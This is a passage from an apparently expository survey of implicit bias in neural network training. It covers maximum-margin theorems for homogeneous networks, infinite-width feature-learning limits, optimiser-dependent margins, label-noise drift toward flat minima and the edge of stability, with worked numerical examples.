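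In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) extended the description to several inputs by replacing the second derivative with a higher-order derivative integrated over hyperplanes. Neither paper's formula for the norm shows by itself that training minimises the norm.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved such a result for classification. Their theorem concerns gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network with the logistic loss or another loss with an exponential tail. The initial neurons must cover every direction. If the relative weight of each example in the gradient converges, and the distribution of neuron directions, weighted by squared length, also converges, then the limiting classifier solves

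maximise minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) subject to variation norm of f ≤ 1.

This problem is convex, and the theorem gives its global optimum. For finite-width homogeneous networks, the corresponding theorem guarantees only a KKT point.

Competition between directions explains the result. As in linear classification, the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate the gradient. Let qᵢ be the relative weight of example i. In suitably rescaled time, a neuron pointing in direction θ has a squared length that grows at the relative rate 4G(θ), where

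G(θ) = Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢ φ(θ, xᵢ).

If G is 0.5 in one direction and 0.4 in another, the ratio of squared lengths increases by a factor of about 55 over 10 units of time. Eventually the directions that maximise G dominate, and only examples with the smallest margin have positive qᵢ. These two conditions characterise the maximum-margin solution. The initial neurons must cover every direction because a direction with no neurons at the start could never dominate.

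Whether training always converges in this sense remains open, and Chizat and Bach gave no convergence rate, even for infinite width. Their main theorem requires differentiable neurons, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU. Chizat and Bach proved a version for ReLU with continuously distributed inputs, under a further assumption they call "arguably too strong".

### Training both layers or only the output

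If the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output layer is trained, the solution maximises the margin in the RKHS norm instead. Chizat and Bach proved a convergence rate of 1/√t for this case with suitable step sizes.

They also studied an intermediate case, in which training changes each neuron's length but not its direction. As in the diagonal linear network, the effective coefficient is the square of a trained weight, which produces an ℓ1 bias. Training converges at a rate of about log(t)/√t, and its limit approaches the variation-norm solution as the fixed directions fill the sphere. But the number of directions needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. Training both layers lets the neurons move to useful directions, but no convergence rate is known for this case.

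The variation norm can help when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Let Δ be the smallest distance between examples of opposite classes after projecting the inputs onto the best r-dimensional subspace, and let R bound the length of the inputs. Chizat and Bach bounded the test error of the variation-norm classifier by a term that grows roughly like (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n. Their bound for the kernel classifier replaces r with the full input dimension d. With r = 2 and d = 15, the exponents are about 2.5 and 9. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel classifier needs more data.

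Experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons support this distinction. The inputs had up to at least 15 coordinates, but the classes depended only on which of nine clusters contained the first two. Training both layers gave a lower test error than training the output layer alone. With only two coordinates, training both layers produced class boundaries made of straight segments, while training the output layer alone produced smooth curves. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021), a review that includes these experiments, attributes the straight segments to the norm's bias toward sparse solutions.

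In another run, Chizat and Bach observed both biases in succession. They initialised the network's weights with standard deviation 40 and used a small step size. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, as the linearised network would. With much longer training, it approached the maximum-margin solution for the variation norm instead. An analysis that correctly described the early phase would therefore have predicted the wrong limit.

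### Regression with noise and weight decay

For regression, Liang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every step of stochastic gradient descent and used weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights. They then did not need to assume that training converges over time, because an earlier theorem by Mei and colleagues guarantees that an infinitely wide network with smooth, bounded neurons approaches a unique long-run distribution from almost any reasonable start. This distribution minimises the penalised loss minus a multiple of its entropy, which measures how spread out the neurons are.

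Liang and colleagues applied this theorem to a smoothed and truncated ReLU. They first took the width to infinity, then the training time, and then removed the smoothing. Finally, they let the noise go to zero as the truncation level went to infinity. They proved that every function obtained this way is continuous and piecewise linear, and that its slope can change across at most 2P − 1 hyperplanes. P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the division that leaves one group empty.

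If the distribution of neurons also converges in a suitable sense, the incoming weights and biases align along at most 2P − 1 directions. Neurons that share a direction can be merged, so the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a finite one. Liang and colleagues call this effective width collapse. They also proved that each remaining direction produces a different pattern of positive, zero and negative inputs to the activation on the training data.

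Earlier proofs of such a collapse with several inputs required special data, such as orthogonal inputs, but this one requires only distinct inputs. The bound does not depend on the width, but it can be very large. It is 19 for 10 points on a line and about 3.5 × 10¹³ for 100 points in general position in 10 dimensions. In the paper's example with 1,000 neurons and two input coordinates, the weights gathered along far fewer directions than there were neurons.

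Weight decay makes this partly a result about explicit regularisation. The penalty must remain positive in the limit, so the solution generally does not fit the data exactly. The penalty also affects where the function bends. For two training inputs, −2 and 2, with the same label, Liang and colleagues proved that the function can bend only at −½ and ½.

The network might learn a function that bends instead of a constant because the variation norm counts the bias. The constant function 1, produced by a bias alone, has variation norm 1. The function (σ(2x + 1) + σ(1 − 2x))/5 also equals 1 at both training inputs, but its norm is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Between −½ and ½, it equals 0.4.

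### Scaling deep networks

In deep networks, the scaling must be chosen for every layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered fully connected networks in which the multiplier and initial size of each layer's weights, and the overall learning rate, are powers of the width. Some choices make training unstable, and others leave the function unchanged. They proved that every remaining choice leads to exactly one of two limits: a feature-learning limit, in which the last hidden layer's representation changes, or a kernel limit, in which the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

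| Scaling | Learning rate | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | order 1/m | Kernel |
| NTK | order 1 | Kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | order m | Feature learning |
| Maximal update | order 1 | Feature learning |

The standard scaling is the default in PyTorch. Training with it becomes unstable as the width grows unless the learning rate shrinks, and the largest stable learning rate leads to a kernel limit. Finite networks with this scaling can still learn features, but feature learning disappears as they widen. Yang and Hu's maximal update scaling lets every layer change as much as possible without instability. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

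The classification implies that pretraining in a kernel limit cannot help with later tasks, because it leaves the last layer's features essentially as they were at random initialization. It also implies that a model that lets the tangent kernel change but holds the next kernel in the chain fixed is not the infinite-width limit of any of these scalings, although it may still be a useful correction at finite width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, for which the kernel limit has a nonlinear counterpart where pretraining also does not help.

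Yang and Hu take the width to infinity while keeping the number of training steps fixed. In a very wide layer, the neurons' activations behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, even during training. Yang and Hu therefore calculate the limits by updating this distribution at each step.

"Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" tests the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec, a method for learning word vectors from text, and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the limit did better than the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as their width increased. The NTK's word vectors for American cities and states looked essentially random, whereas those from the feature-learning limit separated the two groups.

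### Equations for the changing kernel

In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) described the same feature-learning limit using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics. In their theory, a parameter γ₀ controls the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 the tangent kernel stays fixed, and at γ₀ = 1 the equations agree with those of Yang and Hu.

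The theory uses two kernels for each layer. One compares the layer's activations on two inputs at two times, and the other compares the gradients backpropagated through it. Multiplying the two kernels at each layer and summing over layers gives the tangent kernel.

The equations are circular because the kernels determine how a typical neuron behaves throughout training, and the neurons' average behaviour determines the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved them by guessing the kernels, sampling many neurons' paths through training, averaging over these paths to get new kernels, and repeating until the kernels stopped changing. Deep linear networks don't require sampling because their kernels satisfy algebraic equations.

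The solutions predicted how wide finite networks train at various depths and strengths of feature learning. They remained accurate in some cases where a fixed kernel or a first-order correction failed. In an experiment on CIFAR images, convolutional networks of different widths had similar losses and kernels during training when they had the same γ₀, which sets the strength of feature learning. This supports using the limit to describe finite networks, as long as γ₀ is held fixed across widths.

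Solving these equations tracks the network through training but does not give a formula for where training ends. The kernels depend on the labels and on the residuals at all earlier times. With 100 examples and 100 time points, a single kernel has 100 million entries. The derivation also keeps the training time and the number of examples fixed as the width grows, so it does not establish what happens in the limit of long training.

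The equations also do not provide a regulariser R for comparing zero-loss functions. In the linearised regime, changing the labels changes only the vector that multiplies H⁻¹, but when features are learned it changes the kernels, so the equations have to be solved again from the start.

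## What does the last phase of training reveal about classifiers?

For a homogeneous classifier, the final direction of the weights must satisfy a condition that we can write down before training. This holds at any width or depth and from any starting point, as long as the network eventually classifies all its training examples correctly. The condition usually allows several directions, but for some kinds of data it allows only one.

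### Why classification is easier than regression

In regression, training can stop anywhere in the zero-loss set, and the stopping point depends on the whole training path, as in the single ReLU neuron example. With the logistic or exponential loss, once a homogeneous network classifies every example correctly, its weights grow without bound, as a linear classifier's do, and only their direction θ/‖θ‖ matters in the limit.

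The examples with the smallest margins again come to dominate the gradient. Let qᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) be the margin of example i. With the exponential loss L = Σᵢ exp(−qᵢ), example i enters the gradient with weight exp(−qᵢ). If two examples have margins 1 and 2, the first has about 2.7 times the weight of the second. If larger network parameters raise the margins to 10 and 20, the ratio is about 22,000.

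### The theorem for homogeneous networks

Suppose that f(x; cθ) = cᴰ f(x; θ) for every c > 0. For a ReLU network without biases, the degree D is the number of layers. The normalised margin, minᵢ qᵢ/‖θ‖ᴰ, depends only on the direction of the weights. Finding the direction that maximises it is equivalent to the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) assumes that the exponential loss falls below 1 at some time, which requires every margin to be positive. It proves that under gradient flow the loss then tends to zero, the weights grow to infinity, and every limit point of their direction lies along a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem. The theorem also covers the logistic and cross-entropy losses, for which the total loss must fall below log 2. For gradient descent with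 finite steps, the proof requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

Lyu and Li did not prove that the parameter direction θ/‖θ‖ converges, and for some smooth homogeneous functions it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it converges for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers by showing that its path has finite length.

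A KKT point is a θ that meets the constraints and for which there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), and λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) > 1.

The weights are thus a combination of the output gradients on the examples with the smallest margin. In a linear model, ∇f(xᵢ; θ) is just xᵢ, and only the maximum-margin solution satisfies these conditions. In a nonlinear network, the gradients depend on θ, so the conditions can have many solutions.

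For smooth networks, Lyu and Li also showed that the limiting direction is the maximum-margin solution of a linear model whose features are the network's gradients with respect to its weights, evaluated at the limit. This resembles the description of the linearised regime, but it uses the tangent kernel at the end of training, which we do not know in advance.

### Why the normalised margin rises

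The proof follows a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

γ = log(1/L)/‖θ‖ᴰ.

With n examples, log(1/L) is at most the smallest margin and at least that margin minus log n, so γ approaches the normalised margin as the weights grow. Differentiating f(x; cθ) = cᴰ f(x; θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇f = Df. Under gradient flow, therefore,

d/dt ½‖θ‖² = −θ·∇L = D Σᵢ qᵢ exp(−qᵢ) ≥ D L log(1/L),

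because every qᵢ is at least log(1/L). The loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so

d/dt log log(1/L) = ‖∇L‖²/(L log(1/L)) ≥ D‖∇L‖²/(−θ·∇L) ≥ D(−θ·∇L)/‖θ‖² = D d/dt log‖θ‖.

The last inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left shows that log γ never decreases.

Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only if −∇L points along θ, so γ rises whenever the weights change direction. But γ cannot exceed the largest possible normalised margin, so −∇L must at times be almost parallel to θ as the weights grow to infinity. At those times, θ is nearly a combination of the vectors yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) with positive coefficients, and examples with larger margins contribute almost nothing. These are approximately the KKT conditions, and Lyu and Li proved that they hold exactly in the limit.

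### A KKT point that is not a local optimum

The margin can rise during training without reaching its maximum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. At the start, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is active on neither.

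The second neuron receives no gradient, so it never changes. The first neuron alone must classify both inputs, and its incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), a direction in which both inputs have a small positive component. Scaled to margin 1, the limit has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2 for the first neuron, and zero weights for the second. The squared norm of this limit is 8, while a network that uses one neuron for each input reaches the same margin with a squared norm of about 3.88.

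The limit is not a local minimum. Tilting the first neuron slightly towards the second input, and using the second neuron to make up the lost margin on the first input, can lower the squared norm from 8 to 7.59, and smaller changes of this kind also lower it. The KKT conditions still hold at the limit because they involve only first derivatives. The second neuron's contribution is a product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so its first derivative is zero when both are zero.

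With Gaussian initial weights, a two-neuron network starts in this configuration about 0.6% of the time, but the shortfall can then be arbitrarily large. For the inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the squared norm at the limit is 200, whereas the minimum is about 4. Chizat and Bach's infinite-width analysis excludes this configuration by requiring that neurons initially cover every direction.

Vardi and colleagues also found stronger guarantees in some cases. Fully connected linear networks of any depth converge to a global optimum. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the limit is a local but not necessarily global optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

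This guarantee does not extend to three layers. The diagonal linear network f = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼcⱼxⱼ is a counterexample when it is trained on the single input (1, 1) with label +1 and all weights start at 1. By symmetry, both coordinates stay equal, so the squared norm at margin 1 is about 3.78. Using only one coordinate would reduce it to 3, and any uneven split gives a smaller norm than the equal one.

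### Several local optima

Even if training always reached a local optimum, there could be more than one. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied deep linear classifiers in which training also adjusts the feature vector of each example. One possible outcome is neural collapse, in which the average feature vectors of the classes are as far apart in angle as possible. Garrod et al. proved that neural collapse is always a local optimum of the margin problem, but in deeper models with enough classes it is not the global optimum.

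For example, with four classes and four trained matrices (counting the matrix of features), each of norm 1, neural collapse gives a margin of 1/9. Placing the classes at the corners of a square gives a larger margin, 1/8, even though the angles between neighboring classes are smaller. The square needs only two dimensions instead of three, so each matrix can concentrate its norm on fewer directions, and their product is larger in those directions.

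The training dynamics near initialization influence which optimum the network reaches. Garrod and colleagues found that larger singular values grow faster there, which favours low-rank solutions, and that this effect strengthens with depth. Random initialization in a wide network instead favours neural collapse. They also suggest that the low-rank solutions may generalise worse, because their larger margins come from more confident outputs rather than better class separation.

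### How slowly the direction converges

Lyu and Li proved that ‖θ‖ grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/D). In a three-layer network, doubling the norm therefore requires raising the training time to roughly the eighth power, for example from 100 to 10¹⁶.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained with a constant learning rate had a normalised margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent. Practical training therefore usually stops long before the limit the theorem describes.

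A network can make good predictions before it gets close to that limit. Vardi cites Shamir's proof that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent much earlier achieves a large enough margin on most of the examples to generalise well. He notes that the known margin bounds for nonlinear networks may be too loose to explain their performance in practice.

### Nearly orthogonal data

For some data, every KKT point is the same point, so the theorem does determine the solution. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved this for two-layer leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights of ±1/√m. If all n inputs have length r and the activation has slope γ for negative inputs, their condition is

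r² ≥ (3n/γ³) maxᵢ≠ⱼ |xᵢ·xⱼ|.

The maximum-margin problem then has a single KKT point, which is its global optimum. All neurons with a positive output weight share the same incoming weights v, and all those with a negative one share u, so the hidden weight matrix has rank at most 2. Every training example has the same margin. Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow always reaches a low enough loss, so the result holds from any starting point.

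The network's decision boundary is linear, even though the network is not. With m₁ positive and m₂ negative neurons, its output is proportional to

m₁φ(v·x) − m₂φ(u·x) = φ(m₁v·x) − φ(m₂u·x),

where φ is the leaky ReLU. Since φ is strictly increasing, the output is positive exactly when (m₁v − m₂u)·x is. This linear classifier need not have the largest margin, but it comes close. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and γ = ½, the norm it needs for margin 1 is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

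For Gaussian inputs, the condition requires the dimension to grow roughly as the square of the number of examples, with large constants. With 100 examples and γ = ½, the inputs would need on the order of 10⁸ coordinates. The proof also requires the slope γ to be positive, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that properties such as the linear boundary may fail for ReLU.

A unique solution may still predict badly. Frei and colleagues consider four noisy clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. The first two clusters have one label and the last two the other, so no linear classifier does better than chance. When the dimension is high enough for the condition to hold, the trained network has a linear boundary and a test error of 50%, even though the network could represent the correct rule. They cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can learn a similar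 task if training stops early.

A network can reach low stable rank long before the limit of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For smoothed leaky ReLU networks with small initial weights, Frei and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent reduces it to at most a constant. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) proves that gradient descent also finds networks of low stable rank when the activation is an ordinary leaky ReLU or ReLU. Both results assume nearly orthogonal data.

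Frei and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, which does not satisfy the condition. The stable rank never fell below 74 with the default initialization, but dropped to 3.25 when the initial weights were 50 times smaller. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

### How the optimiser changes the norm

Steepest descent with respect to a norm takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given size in that norm. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value) gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same magnitude.

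*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the KKT theorem to all these algorithms in the limit of small steps. The margin problem then uses each algorithm's own norm instead of the Euclidean norm. The proof is similar to the one above, but replaces Cauchy–Schwarz with the corresponding inequality for a general norm. Gunasekar and colleagues had already proved a margin result of this kind for linear classifiers.

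The table shows the effect on a linear classifier with the single input (2, 1) and label +1. The weights are scaled to margin 1.

| Algorithm | Norm minimised | Weights | Output on (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.40, 0.20) | −0.20 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0.50, 0) | −1.00 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its steps resemble sign descent. It also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant changes the theoretical limit because it eventually dominates the denominator as the gradients shrink towards zero, which makes Adam's steps proportional to the averaged gradient. Tsilivis and colleagues cite proofs by Wang and colleagues that Adam with the constant has the same ℓ2 bias as gradient descent on homogeneous networks.

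Training often ends before the gradients are that small, so the version without the constant may be more realistic. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this version favours a large margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm if the learning rate decays. For Muon, an optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, the relevant norm depends on the largest singular value of each matrix. Both results require smooth networks.

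AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. Tsilivis and colleagues cite work by Xie and Li relating AdamW to sign descent. For sign descent with decay strength λ, each weight follows dθⱼ/dt = ±1 − λθⱼ, so a weight smaller than 1/λ in size stays below that bound. The weights stay finite, so theorems about weights that grow without bound do not apply. The solution also reflects the explicit regularisation from weight decay.

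### Mirror flow on network weights

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a KKT theorem for mirror flow, which replaces the Euclidean geometry of gradient flow with that of a convex potential. Since the weights grow to infinity, the norm in the margin problem depends only on the shape of the potential at large distances. One of their examples is the hyperbolic entropy

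Σⱼ [ θⱼ arcsinh(θⱼ/√λ) − √(θⱼ² + λ) ],

which has the same form as the regulariser for the diagonal linear network. There, the scale parameter moved the solution between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Here, the limit corresponds to the ℓ1 norm for every λ.

However, λ strongly affects how long training takes to approach that limit, because the potential looks like an ℓ1 norm only when the weights are much larger than √λ. With one weight w, input 1 and the exponential loss, mirror flow gives dw/dt = √(w² + λ) exp(−w). Starting from zero, w takes about 1,600 units of time to reach √λ if √λ = 10, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ if √λ = 40.

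The potential also affects which features the network learns. In experiments by Jacobs and Montúfar, hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights in a few neurons, while a potential based on the ℓ3 norm kept many neurons active.

### Self-attention and transformers

Self-attention, the main component of a transformer, combines the vectors of several tokens (such as words) using weights from a softmax. Results on its implicit bias cover much simpler models than a full transformer. Jacobs and Montúfar list single-layer attention as one of the restricted settings where earlier work had characterised mirror flow.

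A small example shows how a margin problem can arise. Suppose a layer attends to two tokens x₁ and x₂ with scores w·x₁ and w·x₂, and training adjusts only w. The value that each token contributes to the output is fixed, and attending to x₁ gives a lower loss. The attention on x₂ is

1/(1 + exp(w·(x₁ − x₂))),

which is close to exp(−w·(x₁ − x₂)) when the first score is much larger. With many such pairs, training then behaves like linear classification on the differences x₁ − x₂, and w grows towards the direction that separates the better tokens from the worse ones with the largest margin.

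This argument applies only once the better token leads in every pair. If the worse token leads by a score of 10, the derivative of the attention with respect to the score difference is about 0.00005, so training may take a very long time to reverse the order. The argument also fails if training changes the token values or the model has more layers.

Several parts of a transformer break the homogeneity assumption:

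- Doubling the query and key weights multiplies the attention scores by 4. If two scores differ by 1, the softmax weights change from 73% and 27% to 98% and 2%, instead of both growing by the same factor.
- A skip connection computes x + W₂σ(W₁x). Doubling the weights multiplies the second term by 4 and leaves the first unchanged.
- Biases after the first hidden layer add terms of a lower degree than the rest of the output.
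- Smooth activations such as GELU and swish are not homogeneous.

With normalisation layers, the problem of minimising the norm may have no solution. These layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before them by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Those weights could therefore shrink towards zero without reducing any margin.

The theorem also requires the network to classify every training example correctly and the total loss over all examples to fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The two language models in the first section had average training losses of about 1.6.

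Some of this behaviour seems to extend beyond homogeneous networks. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise in convolutional networks with biases, and Ji and Telgarsky saw the margins stabilise in DenseNet, an image classifier with biases and skip connections. Vardi describes the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood, but mentions a result suggesting that when a model is a sum of homogeneous networks with different degrees, training may favour solutions that discard the networks of the lowest degree.

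## Which zero-loss solutions do step size and gradient noise favour?

Gradient flow stops when it reaches the zero-loss set, because the gradient there is zero. Real training takes finite steps and often uses noisy gradients, so it can keep moving along the set and cannot settle at solutions where the loss curves too steeply. Both effects tend to favour flatter solutions, although these do not always predict better.

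For example, a model with two weights, u and v, and loss L = ½(uv − 1)² has zero loss on the curve uv = 1. On this curve, the matrix of second derivatives of L has eigenvalues u² + v² and 0, so the sharpness (the largest curvature of the training loss) is u² + v². The sharpness is 16.06 at (4, ¼) and reaches its minimum on the curve, 2, at (1, 1). Gradient flow conserves u² − v², so it ends at a sharp solution if this difference is large at the start.

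### Label noise

Stochastic gradient descent with label noise adds a fresh random number to the label at every step. Suppose this number, ε, is +σ or −σ with equal probability, and let g = uv − 1 − ε. One step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Squaring and subtracting gives

u² − v² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²).

Without noise, g tends to zero as training fits the label, so the difference stops changing. With noise, g² averages at least σ², so for small enough steps the difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift along the curve from (4, ¼) towards (1, 1). With σ = 1, the difference halves roughly every 7,000 steps for η = 0.01 and every 700,000 steps for η = 0.001.

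Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found the general form of this drift for the squared loss and any smooth network. Near the zero-loss set, the weights drift towards local minima of

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²,

the mean squared gradient norm of the outputs. In the two-weight model, this is u² + v².

The derivation uses the loss averaged over the examples, L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², and its matrix of second derivatives H at a zero-loss point. All the residuals are zero there, so H is the average of the matrices ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The sum of H's eigenvalues, tr H, is therefore the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the examples.

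Label noise keeps pushing the weights away from the zero-loss point, and the loss pulls them back. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ > 0, each step adds noise of variance η²σ²λ and removes a fraction ηλ of the displacement. The two effects balance when the displacement's variance is about ησ²/2, regardless of λ.

These fluctuations average to zero, but their effect on the gradient does not, because the curvature varies with the weights. To second order, they add (ησ²/4)∇tr H to the average gradient. The loss counteracts this extra term in directions that change the outputs, but not along the zero-loss set, so at each step the weights drift by η²σ²/4 times the downhill slope of tr H along the set.

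The mean squared gradient norm is also the average of the tangent kernel values K(xᵢ, xᵢ). In a linearised network the kernel is fixed, so there is no drift. Consistent with this, Blanc and colleagues observed that the effect disappears in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer.

In three settings, they found that the drift leads to simpler solutions. When a matrix UUᵀ is fitted to random Gaussian measurements, the penalty is on average proportional to the matrix's nuclear norm. They tested this on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5, with 2,500 measurements and U starting at the identity. Training with label noise recovered the matrix, whereas training without it fitted the measurements but had a large test error. Unlike the earlier low-rank results, this one did not need small starting weights.

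At a local minimum of the penalty, a two-layer ReLU network with one input provably computes a function that switches between bending upwards and downwards no more often than the data require. In a two-layer tanh or sigmoid network trained on a single example, the hidden neurons end up in at most two active groups, and the neurons in each group behave identically on that example.

### Following the drift over longer times

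The theorem of Blanc and colleagues covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. For η = 0.0001, that is 2.5 million steps and a distance of about 0.025, up to constant factors. This distance tends to zero with η, so the theorem shows the direction of the drift but not where it ends. Each step moves the weights by order η² along the set of zero-loss solutions, so following them over a fixed distance takes on the order of η⁻² steps.

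Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many local analyses to cover these longer times. They proved that training with label noise comes close to an approximate stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B for batches of B examples and

R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − (η/2)∇²L(θ)).

For small η, R is close to one quarter of the trace, which agrees with the derivation above. At larger step sizes, R penalises large eigenvalues more heavily. In the two-weight model with η = 0.1, R is about 8.1 at (4, ¼), twice the small-step value of 4.0. At (1, 1), R is 0.53 and the small-step value is 0.50.

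Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, took the limit of small η with time measured in units of η⁻² steps. In this limit, the weights follow a gradient flow on (σ²/4) tr H within the zero-loss set. Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise, for which the limiting motion along the set may be random.

Both analyses assume that training starts near a solution or in a region from which gradient flow reaches one. In general, they show only that training leads to a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its global minimum. In the two-weight model, weights that start at (−4, −¼) drift towards (−1, −1), because the drift cannot take them to the other branch of the curve. With small steps, leaving one basin of attraction for another usually takes on the order of exp(1/η) steps, far more than η⁻².

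For the diagonal linear network wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², Li and colleagues proved that the drift reaches a global minimum of the penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of the terms uⱼ² + vⱼ², whose smallest value for a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|. Training with label noise therefore minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm from almost any start, even in the linearised regime. Noiseless training in that regime approximately minimises the ℓ2 norm. When the true weights are sparse, training with label noise needs far fewer random examples.

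The weights in this norm depend on the data. For the earlier example with input (2, 1) and label 5, the penalty is proportional to 4|a| + |b|, which is smallest at (0, 5) on the line 2a + b = 5. Training from a small initialization without label noise leads to a solution near (2.5, 0) instead. On the new input (0, 1), the first solution predicts 5 and the second predicts about 0. The two methods agree better when all input coordinates have the same average square, as they do for the random sign inputs that Li and colleagues studied.

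### The largest stable step

Even without gradient noise, the step size η limits which solutions gradient descent can settle at. Near a solution with sharpness S, each step multiplies a small displacement in the sharpest direction by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, the displacement changes sign and grows at every step, so training cannot settle at that solution unless it lands there exactly.

In the two-weight model, η = 0.1 gives a limit of 20, so both (4, ¼) and (1, 1) are stable. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so (4, ¼) is unstable and a small error there grows about sevenfold at each step. The remaining stable solutions with positive weights have u between about 0.52 and 1.93.

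A run that starts near an unstable solution may converge to a flatter one, as in the catapult effect. With η = 0.2, the stability limit on sharpness is 10. From (4, 0.26), the magnitude of the error uv − 1 grows from 0.04 to 5.8 in seven steps. Training then settles near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. From the same start with η = 0.5, the weights diverge.

### The edge of stability

In deep networks, training often reaches the stability limit and stays there. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling in the long run.

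One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to oscillate in the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training then continued to make progress. In another run, reducing the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness rise again, to the new limit of 300. The step size therefore acts like a constraint on sharpness during training as well as at its end.

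Gradient descent can need extremely small steps to stay below the limit. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 to stay stable throughout. They did not know why sharpness rises. Sharpness rose less in wider networks, as we would expect of networks approaching the linearised regime.

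The oscillations may explain why training does not diverge. Like the fluctuations from label noise, they change the average gradient to second order, in a direction that lowers the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) uses this kind of averaging to derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the smooth path around which an optimiser oscillates. In experiments, the flow accurately predicted long stretches of training, but solving it takes a lot of computation except for small networks and datasets. It also becomes less accurate at very large step sizes and may not work well for ReLU networks.

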